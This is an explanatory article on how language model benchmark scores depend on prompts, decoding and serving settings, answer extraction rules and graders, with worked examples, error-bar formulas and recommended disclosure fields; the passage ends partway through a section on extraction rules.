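# Reporting standards for language model evaluations: disclosing graders, extraction rules and decoding settings

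## How an answer becomes a score

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To measure how well a model reasons, writes code or recalls facts, its developer or an outside tester gives it a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, and publishes the share of correct answers. The score also depends on how the tester words the questions, runs the model, finds the answer in its output and decides what to accept as correct. Two testers who make different choices can get different scores from the same model on the same benchmark. Reporting standards for evaluations list the choices that a tester should publish along with the score.

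### One question, from prompt to mark

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) introduced GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 word problems written by people, each needing two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one training example, reprinted in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. The task is to find how many clips she sells altogether, and the reference answer is 72.

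An evaluator has to turn each GSM8K problem into a prompt, the text that the model receives. The template in the tutorial for lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used program from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, puts "Question:" before the problem and "Answer:" after it. Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, also puts ten worked examples in front by default. A report can call the result from either prompt a GSM8K score.

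To write an answer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step, and the decoding settings control how the program picks one and when it stops. At temperature 0, the program always picks the most probable token. A higher temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be picked, so the same question can get a different answer on a second run. The generation cap limits the number of tokens in an answer. If it is too low, the text may break off at "48 / 2 = 24", before the total appears. A stop sequence is a string, such as a line break, that ends the answer as soon as the model produces it.

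Suppose the model writes, "In May she sold 24. That makes 72 clips, which is 24 more than in April." A reader can see that the answer is 72, but a program needs an extraction rule, a procedure that picks the final answer out of the text. A rule that takes the last number returns 24, and one that looks for "The answer is" followed by a number returns nothing. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines a single GSM8K configuration that includes both rules. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the same stored GSM8K answers scored from 54.59% to 90.37% depending on which of three extraction rules was used.

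A grader then scores whatever the extraction rule returns. The simplest grader checks whether two strings are identical, so it rejects "seventy-two" when the expected answer is "72" unless someone has provided for that. Other graders are people, programs that run tests, or language models, often called LLM judges in the literature and here called model graders. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the trade-offs. Code-based graders are fast, cheap and reproducible but reject valid answers in an unexpected form. Model graders can handle free text, but their verdicts can vary between runs and need checking against human ones. Human experts are slow and expensive, but their judgments are the standard for calibrating model graders.

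The last step combines the marks into one number. The tester needs a denominator rule, which specifies whether missing, refused or unreadable answers count as wrong or are excluded from the calculation. If a model answers 720 of 1,000 questions correctly and 100 of its answers are unreadable, its score is 72% if the unreadable answers count as wrong and 80% if they are excluded.

### The pipeline as a formula

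The whole chain from test question to reported score is an evaluation pipeline. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write it as a set of nested functions:

score(m) = A( E( I( m, P(D) ) ) )

The formula reads from the inside out. D is the dataset, which contains the questions and their reference answers. P is the prompt specification, which turns each question into the text that the model receives. I is inference, which runs the model m on these prompts. E covers extraction and grading, which turn each generated text into a mark. A is aggregation, which combines the marks into one score. The model is only one of several inputs, so a difference between two scores measures a difference between two models only if D, P, I, E and A are the same for both, or if the remaining differences do not matter.

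Berriche and colleagues break the last four functions down into nine configuration fields. The clips question shows what each one decides.

| Stage | Configuration field | What it decides for the clips question |
|---|---|---|
| P | Prompt template | The wording around the problem, with or without worked examples |
| P | Chat formatting | How the software marks the text as a message from a user |
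| I | Decoding | The temperature and the rule for picking each token |
| I | Maximum new tokens (the generation cap) | Whether the working has room to reach the total |
| I | Stop sequences | Whether a line break ends the answer |
| E | Extraction rule | The last number, or the number after a set phrase |
| E | Scoring rule | Whether "seventy-two" earns the mark for "72" |
| E | Denominator policy (the denominator rule) | Whether an answer with no readable number counts as wrong |
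| A | Aggregation rule | How the marks on all the problems combine |

All nine choices can affect the score substantially. In their audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues found single choices that moved a model's score by more than 80 percentage points. Even aggregation, which looks the most harmless, can change a score by several points. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) report a difference of that size on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, between averaging over all questions and averaging first within each subject.

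As a checklist, the nine fields have two gaps. There is no field for D, although benchmarks exist in several versions. The "scoring rule" field also covers too much when the grader is a language model, because that model has its own prompt and decoding settings. Berriche and colleagues recommend keeping all of these fixed, along with the choice of model.

Most testers use a harness, which is software that runs the whole evaluation, from sending the prompts to averaging the scores. A harness supplies a default for any setting the tester does not specify, so the tester may not know which settings were used. These defaults differ between harnesses. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared four harnesses on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions, and found four different prompts and default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1.

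Extraction, grading and the denominator rule come after the model answers, so someone who doubts one of them can apply an alternative to the stored answers without running the model again. But testing a different prompt or temperature requires new answers. Re-marking is possible only if the tester kept the item-level results, meaning the model's output and mark for every question, because nobody can recover individual answers from an average. Epoch AI publishes the prompt, response and score for each question in its own tests.

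### How precise a score is

Even with every field fixed, a score depends on which questions happen to be in the benchmark. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger pool that the tester might have asked. The standard error estimates how far the score would typically move with another draw. When every answer is simply right or wrong, with s the share correct and n the number of questions, the formula is:

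standard error = √( s × (1 − s) / n )

If a model gets 77% of 198 questions right, the standard error of its score is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 198), or about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 71% to 83%. With 1,319 questions, the size of the GSM8K test set, the standard error at the same score would be 1.2 points.

A three-point variation in scores is enough to account for many apparent findings. When Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. With only 198 questions, the test is too small to show whether the settings had an effect.

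The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the grouping, compared with 0.44 without it. The standard error covers only the variation from which questions were drawn, so it doesn't reflect the effect of an undisclosed choice such as the extraction rule. The lowest GSM8K score in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, 54.59%, has a standard error of about 1.4 points, but a change of extraction rule moved it by almost 36 points.

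Comparisons between two models need more than two error bars. If each score has a standard error of three points, the difference between them has one of about 4.2 points, provided the two sets of marks are unrelated. They seldom are, because models tend to find the same questions hard. With r for the correlation between the two models' marks, the standard error of the difference is:

√( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂ )

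If the correlation (r) between two models' marks is 0.5, the uncertainty in the difference between their scores falls from 4.2 points to 3 without adding any questions. Calculating r requires both models' marks on every question, which is another reason to publish item-level results. The Python library *evalci* (2026) takes a table of these marks as its input. Its paper re-analyses a public comparison of several models and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

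### Three purposes of disclosure

Calls for "transparency" in evaluation tend to run together three purposes that need different information.

One purpose of disclosure is to let others rerun the test. This requires the most information, including all nine fields, the dataset version and the exact model. Biderman and colleagues consider full prompts necessary but not sufficient for reproduction, and they recommend also releasing the evaluation code because authors leave out details they think are obvious. For models that outsiders can reach only through a company's servers, Berriche and colleagues add the exact model identifier and the time of the run. Some tests can't be rerun however much is disclosed, because the developer never released the model.

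Another purpose of disclosure is to let readers compare two scores. Readers need to know whether the two pipelines were the same, and a short label can establish that if it covers every relevant field and the tester cannot easily get it wrong. They also need the number of questions and the standard error, and ideally both sets of item-level results. They don't need to be able to run anything, so they can compare scores even when the questions are secret.

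Readers may also want to know whether a result was picked from several, and a complete description of the published pipeline does little to show this. Suppose the tester behind the stored GSM8K answers had published only the 90.37% score, along with the answers, the code and the exact extraction rule. Readers could have confirmed the score without learning that the other two rules gave 87.87% and 54.59%. (*Inference for Reasoning Models* does report all three.) To detect selective reporting, readers need to know which settings and graders the tester tried, the result from each, and which grader the tester had named as primary before seeing any results. Biderman and colleagues describe evaluations as advertisements as well as scorecards, and they report pressure to choose favourable tasks and flattering prompts.

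### Two precedents

Machine translation researchers met the comparison problem early. The field's standard measure, BLEU, scores a translation by how many of its short word sequences also occur in a human reference translation. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, pointed out that BLEU is a family of measures whose results depend partly on how a program splits the reference text into words. Post scored the output of one translation system under several common schemes and found differences of up to 1.8 points, often more than the gain that a new method could show. Of seven well-cited papers, four did not make clear which scheme they had used. Post's remedy was a program, SacreBLEU, that downloads the reference translations, splits them in one fixed way and prints a version string to paste into the paper. The string is a chain of short codes, such as `t.wmt14` for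 the 2014 test set of the Conference on Machine Translation. The other codes in Post's example record that the scoring was case-sensitive, that the translation went from English to German and that there was one reference, along with the smoothing method, the word-splitting scheme and the SacreBLEU version. Two scores with identical strings are comparable, but *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021) observes that researchers often left the string out. The string also identifies the dataset, which the nine fields do not. This matters because two versions of the 2014 test set were in circulation, one with 2,737 sentences and one with 3,004.

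In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA model scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to differences between three implementations of the test. LLaMA-65B, the largest model, scored 63.6% with the original code from MMLU's creators, 63.7% with Stanford's HELM and 48.8% with EleutherAI's harness. The prompts differed only slightly, but each implementation determined the model's answer differently. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters A to D and took the highest, even if the model would have written something else. HELM required the model to generate the correct letter. EleutherAI's harness compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. This did not always lower scores, since the weaker model GPT-NeoX-20B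 scored 33.3% on EleutherAI's harness and about 26% on the other two. The order of the models also changed, with Falcon-40B ahead of LLaMA-65B on EleutherAI's harness and behind it on the others. EleutherAI's community then rewrote its version to match the original. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still found developers reporting MMLU scores from non-standard prompts. It published its own results using a standard prompt, along with every raw prompt and prediction.

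## Prompt, decoding and serving settings

The prompt, a decoding setting or the software that runs the model can stop the model from producing an answer, and no extraction rule or grader can then recover one. Most experiments on these settings use small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because testers can control every setting only when they run the model on their own machines.

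### The prompt and its worked examples

The prompt for CyberMetric, a multiple-choice cybersecurity test, ends by telling models to answer in the format "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter from A to D. Berriche and colleagues gave 500 of its questions to ten models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 96.0%. Google's Gemma-4 copied the X literally on 404 questions and scored 4.0%. Foundation-Sec, a model specialised for cybersecurity, returned nothing on 490 questions and scored 1.0%. Two more models failed in similar ways. All four gave valid answers once the researchers removed the placeholder, so Gemma-4's score with the original prompt did not measure its knowledge of cybersecurity.

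Chat software also adds markers to the tester's prompt to identify it as a user's message, and these can interfere with the scoring method. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Luv Verma ran the open-weight model Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four configurations. Three scored between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position after the chat markers, where the model did not reliably put its letter, and scored 21.1%, worse than guessing. The corresponding gap was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 points for Mistral-7B, so readers cannot correct for the mismatch by adding a constant.

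The order of the worked examples in a prompt can change a model's score, and it is easy to overlook. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples before each of 1,000 MMLU questions and changed only their order. The model scored 35.8%, 48.0%, 51.0%, 68.9% and 69.8% with the five orders tried. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance in which questions were drawn cannot explain the 34-point range. The lowest score came from the order in which the source listed the examples, which a tester would use by default. "Five-shot MMLU" is therefore an incomplete description, though the experiment covered only one model and five of the 120 possible orders, so it doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

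Asking a model to write out its reasoning can matter as much. On a task of identifying attack techniques, Berriche and colleagues compared a plain question, a question with four examples and a request for step-by-step reasoning. The gap between the best and worst prompts was 7 points for the median model and as much as 40 points for one model. The task's extraction rule uses only the last line, so a model that names the right techniques in its reasoning but omits them from that line gets no credit.

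A tester can disclose the full prompt setup by publishing the complete text of at least one prompt as the model received it, along with the template that builds the others. The complete text includes the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the question), the chat markers and the worked examples in order.

### Temperature and sampling rule

Running a model at temperature 0 is also called greedy decoding. Above 0, the program draws tokens at random, and two common parameters limit which tokens it can draw. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

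The paper that introduced CyberMetric specifies temperature 1.0, top-p 0.9 and top-k 50, but the script released with it sets none of these and in effect runs at temperature 0. When Berriche and colleagues tried both on the same 500 questions, Primus-Merged, a small cybersecurity model, scored 17.2% at temperature 0 and 57.2% with the documented settings. Its mark changed on 274 questions. At temperature 0 the model tended to continue writing the instructions instead of answering the questions, and random sampling often prevented this. The experiment therefore measured how well the model kept to a format far more than it measured knowledge of security.

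For most of the other models, the choice made little difference. GPT-5.4 gained 0.2 points with the documented settings, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 0.2, and scores for eight of the ten models changed by 3 points or less. A tester can't know beforehand whether the settings will make much difference for a given model, and recording the values takes one line. The values should come from the program that ran, since in this case those in the paper differed from those in the code.

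### Generation cap, stop sequences and reasoning budget

Verma ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions at temperature 0 and changed only the generation cap.

| Generation cap (tokens) | Accuracy | Truncation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The 256-token score of 51.55% is more likely to mislead readers than the score of 0.08%, which anyone would question. A mediocre model could plausibly score 51.55%, and only the truncation rate shows that most of the answers were cut off.

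In a second sweep, Verma found no gain from raising the cap above 1,024 tokens. The score was 93.25% at caps of 1,024 and 2,048, and 93.18% at 4,096. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 changed seven final answers, but it corrected none and made one wrong. The average answer grew only from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens, because a model normally stops when it has finished. A tester who is unsure should therefore set the cap high, although a few runaway answers may use all of it. Verma's procedure is to raise the cap on a separate sample of questions until the truncation rate is near zero and the score levels off, and to repeat this for each model, task and prompt format.

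He recommends publishing four length fields with every score:

- the generation cap
- the distribution of actual answer lengths, preferably the median and high percentiles
- the truncation rate
- the conditions that make the software stop

Evaluations of reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer, need to report the lengths of the reasoning and the answer separately. With reasoning switched on and a cap of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used all of them on reasoning, never reached an answer and scored 8.4%.

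A token cap can also cause failures that the truncation rate does not reveal. SecEval, another cybersecurity benchmark, allows five tokens per answer, which is enough for a few letters. Berriche and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 through Microsoft's Azure service, which accepts no limit below 16 and rejected all 2,189 requests. The evaluation program stored the error messages as answers, matched stray letters from A to D in some of them and reported 0.3% accuracy. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%. The truncation rate could not reveal the fault because there were no answers to truncate, but a count of failed requests would have.

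Stop sequences can cause a similar silent failure. In the same audit, RedSage-Bench ends an answer at the first line break, which works for models that begin with the answer letter. Qwen3.6 begins with reasoning, so a line break in the reasoning left its answers empty, and it scored 0.0%. Berriche and colleagues then removed the stop sequence, left enough room for the reasoning to finish and deleted the reasoning before extracting the answer. The score rose to 85.9%. None of the other nine models had this problem, so the benchmark's designers could have tested several models without noticing it. The share of empty answers can reveal this failure, whereas the share of answers that reach the cap cannot, because these answers stop too early.

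A tester can also prompt a reasoning model to keep its reasoning short. Verma asked Qwen3-8B to stay under 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens on GSM8K, and it used an average of 433, 667 and 735 tokens, respectively. Its accuracy stayed between 89.3% and 92.0%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model in the same family, also overshot the tight budget and undershot the loose ones. GSM8K is easy for both models, so the flat accuracy may not carry over to harder questions. A report that mentions a "256-token reasoning budget" should specify whether the prompt requested it or the software enforced it, and how many tokens the model actually used.

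### Number of samples and how they combine

With sampling switched on, a tester can put each question to the model k times and combine the attempts in several ways. The average over all attempts estimates how often a single try succeeds, and papers call it pass@1. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others:

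pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A majority vote submits the most common answer. "Best of k" can mean either pass@k, where the reference answer determines which attempt counts, or selection of one attempt by a second program that doesn't see the reference answer. Someone using the model on a new problem can only use a method that works without the reference answer.

If a model gets a question right 30% of the time and tries it five times, its average score is 30% and its pass@5 is 83%. A majority vote is right only 16% of the time if the wrong attempts all give the same answer. A report could present any of these figures as a result "from five samples", so it has to state how the samples were combined next to the number.

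Repeated attempts also make an average more precise, up to a limit. Let B be the variance of the success probability from one question to the next, W the average of p × (1 − p) over the questions, and n the number of questions. Then:

standard error = √( (B + W / k) / n )

Suppose a test has 30 questions, like the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, and a model always solves half of them and has a 50% chance of solving each of the others on any attempt. The standard error of its average score is 7.9 percentage points with one attempt per question, 4.8 with 16 and 4.6 with 64. More attempts per question (k) reduce W / k, the variance from differences between attempts at the same question, but not B, the variance between questions. Only adding questions reduces B's contribution to the standard error.

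Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, recommend doing several sampled runs where the budget allows and reporting mean accuracy, average answer length and error bars. They used up to 64 runs on AIME 2024 and four on the larger MATH500. A report should give the number of attempts, the rule for combining them and the score of each run, so that readers can separate variation between runs from variation between questions.

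### Inference software

An inference engine sits between the harness and the model, where it loads the parameters and computes the tokens. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) counted 200 such engines and services. They compared five engines with a reference program, Hugging Face's transformers library, and kept everything else the same: parameters, prompts, 16-bit precision, temperature 0 and graphics processor (GPU). The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest score for each model.

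| Model | GSM8K gap (points) | GPQA Diamond gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.38 | 4.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.24 | 3.54 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 5.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 16.60 | 8.59 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.38 | 3.45 |

The engine hardly affects GSM8K scores for the three Qwen3 models, but the DeepSeek model scored 78.47% with the reference program and 61.87% with Ollama, a popular engine for personal computers. Its final answers differed between the two on more than 360 of the 1,319 questions. The gaps on GPQA Diamond look more uniform, but the test is so small that 5.3 points is only about ten questions.

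Pape and colleagues traced most of the 16.6 points to two defaults in Ollama. The first is a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared and so suits arithmetic poorly, because the same numbers have to recur. Switching it off raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.67 points. Ollama also added an extra marker at the beginning of the prompt, even though it had been set not to alter the prompt, and removing the marker raised the score by 7.35 points. The two gains add up to more than the gap, so they presumably overlap. The remaining differences came from speed optimisations and did not consistently favour any engine.

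In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the five models ranked in the same order as with the reference program. In the exception, two models that were already close changed order on GPQA Diamond. Qwen3 4B led the DeepSeek model by 35.86% to 33.33% with the reference program, but trailed it by 35.35% to 35.86% with an engine called LMDeploy. Safety results also varied between engines, by 8.9 points for the DeepSeek model's vulnerability to prompts meant to defeat its safeguards.

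The engine's name and version are easy to report, but they are not quite enough because few readers will know the engine's defaults, such as its repetition penalty. The tester should also list the values in force, including any defaults left unchanged.

### Numerical precision, and why temperature 0 does not fix the output

The same prompt can give different text even at temperature 0, which many testers use to make outputs repeatable. Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but rounding errors remain, and these depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

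Yuan and colleagues give an example of how the order of addition can change a total in BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used for language models. The next BF16 number above 1 is 1.0078125. Suppose a processor adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, and 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078125. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1 again after rounding. With 32-bit numbers, both orders give the same total.

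Computing a single token takes a huge number of such sums, and their order depends on how many requests the server processes together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how GPU routines split up the same sum differently for batches of different sizes. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab argued that this is the main cause of varying output. The calculation is usually repeatable for a given batch, which counts against the older explanation that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. Willison (2025) quotes the company's conclusion that batch size varies because the load on the server keeps changing. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the service is. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because a seed controls only the sampling (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few specialised parts of the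 network, other requests in the batch can also affect which parts handle a token, according to *DiFR* (2025).

A rounding error changes the text only if two tokens are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the two answers diverged at that word. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that this numerical variation is negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

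Scores can vary with hardware and batch size even at temperature 0, and the size of the effect depends on numerical precision and the benchmark. Yuan and colleagues ran models at that temperature on twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024, the standard deviation of the score across the twelve was 9.15 points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. On MATH500, the BF16 figure was only 1.04 points. Much of the difference between the benchmarks probably comes from test size, since one AIME question is worth 3.3 points.

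Verma tested prefix caching, in which the engine reuses earlier work on a shared opening passage, with three models on five sets of 200 GSM8K questions. Turning it on changed the wording of 34% to 47% of the answers, but the average change in accuracy was only between −0.1 and +0.9 points. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, and a similar or larger number went from wrong to right. The setting therefore matters to anyone studying individual answers, though readers interested only in the average can ignore it.

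Testers can force identical output if they accept slower runs. Thinking Machines Lab wrote GPU routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that these routines produced the same text in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B but cut the number of tokens per second by about 61.5%. Identical output is guaranteed only on one type of GPU, a limit that *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) aims to remove. For a single run at temperature 0, Yuan and colleagues recommend computing in 32-bit numbers. For most evaluations, it is more sensible to use the extra computing time for repeated runs and report an error bar.

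Precision also matters because many people run compressed copies of a model, which store each parameter in fewer bits. Verma compared a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-14B with the 16-bit original. The copy scored 0.7 points lower on MMLU, 0.6 higher on GSM8K and 3.0 lower (five of 164 problems) on HumanEval, a programming test. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored higher than its original on all three. Differences this small may be noise, but they don't support calling a compressed copy "lossless" based on one benchmark. Several compression methods share the label "4-bit", so the report should name the exact file.

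### API providers and frontier models

When a company sells access to a model through an API, testers cannot see most of these settings, and the company can change the engine, the precision or the model itself without notice. Pape and colleagues advise testers to report the provider, the exact model identifier, the date, every request parameter and any system fingerprint, a code some services return to identify their current configuration. Testers who use a router, a service that passes each request to one of several providers, should also record which provider answered each request and whether the router retried failed requests. Pape and colleagues tested only engines on their own hardware, so their figure of 16.6 points does not estimate how far providers differ.

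The same caution applies to frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Pape and colleagues used models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and Verma and Yuan and colleagues used models of similar size. The best evidence on stronger models comes from the audit by Berriche and colleagues, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the developers of both have since released newer models. The CyberMetric placeholder did not cause problems for either model, and temperature had little effect on them. When the researchers replaced all of RedSage-Bench's settings with their own standard ones, GPT-5.4's score changed by at most 0.4 points on any of the benchmark's five tasks.

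But the same standardisation raised GPT-5.4's score from 74% to 87% and Sonnet 4.6's from 70% to 90% on the 100 computer security questions in MMLU, although it also changed the extraction rule and the grader. Strong models seem better at coping with a clumsy prompt, but they can't make up for a setting that causes the server to reject their requests. The five-token limit on SecEval did this, and lowered GPT-5.4's score by 81 points.

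### What to write down

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves (2026)* treats the decoding method and the number of attempts per task as the least that counts as disclosure. It gives only half marks to the paper behind SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, which states both but omits the engine for its open-weight model. The experiments above justify a longer minimum:

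- the exact model version and the date of the run
- one complete prompt, with any worked examples in order
- temperature, top-p, top-k and any penalties
- the generation cap and the truncation rate
- the stop sequences
- the reasoning mode and any reasoning budget
- the number of attempts per question and the rule that combines them
- the inference engine and its version, or the API provider

Prompt, decoding and serving settings fit in a short table that lets readers judge whether two scores are comparable and spot the most common failures. For most of these settings, a bad choice has changed some model's score by more than ten points.

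A full record of the prompt, decoding and serving settings should let someone else find out why a second run gave different results. Verma advises creating the record before the run starts, because one pieced together later can miss the setting that changed the score. How much a tester needs to record depends on whether others should be able to reproduce the average score, the score on each question or the model's exact output.

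| Additional field | What it buys |
|---|---|
| Every prompt as the engine received it | Reveals markers that the software added or left out |
| Lengths of reasoning and answer, separately | Shows whether reasoning used up the room for the answer |
| Reason for stopping, empty answers and failed requests | Separates wrong answers from answers that never existed |
| All parameters in force, including defaults | Exposes settings that nobody chose, such as a repetition penalty |
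| Random seeds and the score of each run | Lets readers calculate the variation between runs |
| Numerical precision and the exact model file | Distinguishes compressed copies that share a name |
| Pinned software versions or a container (a packaged copy of the software) | Lets others rebuild the same software |
| System fingerprint, provider per request and retries | Shows whether a hosted model changed during the test |
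| GPU type and number, batch sizes and cache settings | Helps to explain differences in wording, and is necessary for identical text |
| Output and mark for every question | Allows paired comparisons and re-marking without a new run |

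## Answer extraction and the treatment of unusable answers

Extracting and matching answers is difficult because the same answer can take many forms, and the best automatic tools for recognising that two forms are equivalent are language models, the same kind of system being evaluated. Biderman and colleagues call this the "Key Problem" of language model evaluation. Most benchmarks avoid it by asking for a letter, a number or a short label, but models do not always comply, so the extraction rule must also handle responses in other formats.

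### Markers, last numbers and pattern lists

The simplest extraction rule looks for a fixed marker. GSM8K's reference solutions put four hash signs before the final number, and a tester can ask the model to do the same. The last-number rule takes the last number in the response, with no marker needed. A pattern list checks the response for several phrasings in a fixed order and stops at the first match.

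The table applies one rule of each kind to three possible outputs for the clips question, whose correct answer is 72. The pattern list extracts the number after "answer is" if there is one, otherwise the first number after an equals sign, and otherwise the last number.

| Output | Number after the marker | Last number | Pattern list |
|---|---|---|---|
| `#### 72. In May alone she sold 24.` | 72 | 24 | 24 |
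| `48 / 2 = 24 and 48 + 24 = 72, so she sold 72 clips.` | nothing | 72 | 24 |
| `The answer is 72.00 clips, or 6 dozen.` | nothing | 6 | 72.00 |

Each rule extracts the right answer from one output and misses it in the other two. For a string match to accept "72.00", the tester also needs to normalize the answers, converting both to a common form before comparing them, for instance by removing commas, units and trailing zeros.

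Similar errors occur in real data. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) used the last-number rule to collect ratings from several models. One of them, Grok 4.3, sometimes gave its rating first and then explained it, and on 25 of 2,400 trials the rule recorded a number from the explanation instead. Fourteen of these wrong values were within the permitted range, so a range check could not have caught them. The researchers found them by going back to the stored responses.

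Rules that depend on position have the same weakness. In their audit, Berriche and colleagues compared two rules on a task that asks for a code describing the severity of a software vulnerability. One rule reads only the last line, and the other takes the last code anywhere in the response. The two disagreed on 30.4% of the cases in which at least one of them found a code. The disagreement rate was 0% for GPT-5.4 and 96.5% for Primus-Merged. In the Primus-Merged response that the researchers reprint, the model gives the correct code and then continues with unrelated text. On another benchmark, the same model often began by repeating the list of options, so a rule that took the first letter returned A whatever came next.

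A longer pattern list misses fewer answers but can produce more false matches. *ABCD* (2026) used four patterns on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and for most models the first pattern matched more than 95% of outputs. The later patterns apply only to the remaining outputs and tend to be cruder. The list that Berriche and colleagues wrote for comparison ends by capitalising the text and searching for a standalone A, B, C or D, so it can match the article "a" as option A.

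### Equivalence checkers and language models as extractors

For mathematics, a program called an equivalence checker can test whether two expressions, such as 1/2 and 0.5, have the same value. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes using one to re-evaluate all 3,751 models ever submitted to the company's leaderboard. *Inference for Reasoning Models* also recommends equivalence checking over literal matching, provided that the tester first validates the checker on a hand-labelled sample.

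A checker can only compare the expression it receives. *The Format Tax* (2026) measures how much accuracy a model loses when it has to answer in a required format. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the researchers' extraction rule missed correct answers wrapped in different kinds of markup, even after they added an algebra library. These misses made the loss look larger than it was, and the measured loss shrank when the researchers used a model grader instead.

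Checkers can also accept wrong answers, and testers seldom measure this. *Task presentation and execution paths shape LLM mathematical performance* (2026) tested its scoring program on 201 reference answers and 47 rewritten forms of them, and the program accepted 247 of the 248. The test included no incorrect answers, so, as the paper points out, it does not show how often the program would accept one.

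Answers in words raise the same difficulty, and an algebra library can't resolve it. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, models were marked wrong on 5.5% of the items even when given the relevant rule, and the benchmark classed these as reasoning failures. Many of the answers were correct. The scoring program had rejected "the entire limb" because the reference was "entire_limb", and "2-6" because its dash was a different length. The researchers gave the affected questions a fixed list of options and reran every model on them. In a later version of the benchmark, reasoning failures made up 2.4% of the results.

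A tester can also ask a language model to extract the answer from a response. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) sends each question and response to GPT-4o mini and asks for only the chosen letter, with temperature set to 0 and output capped at four tokens. If the model returns nothing, the paper uses the answer extracted by a list of text patterns.

A capable extractor may supply an answer that the tested model never gave. *TS-Skill* (2026), a time-series benchmark, reduces this risk by showing the extractor a template of the reference answer with the values hidden, and by leaving the marking to an ordinary program. Berriche and colleagues extract and mark answers in one call to GPT-5.4, and their prompt includes the correct answer. They rely on an instruction not to correct, infer or improve what the model wrote. This worked as intended in one case,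 where Llama-3.3's response included the correct software weakness but then contradicted itself several times without reaching a final answer, and the extractor recorded no answer.

### The same answers under three rules

The stored GSM8K answers from the first section came from one run of Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 test questions. The three extraction rules Verma applied to them made different kinds of errors.

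| Extraction rule | Correct answers | Score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% | Takes a number from a closing remark |
| Number after the four-hash marker | 1,159 | 87.87% | Misses final values placed elsewhere |
| Loose pattern list | 720 | 54.59% | Takes a number from the working |

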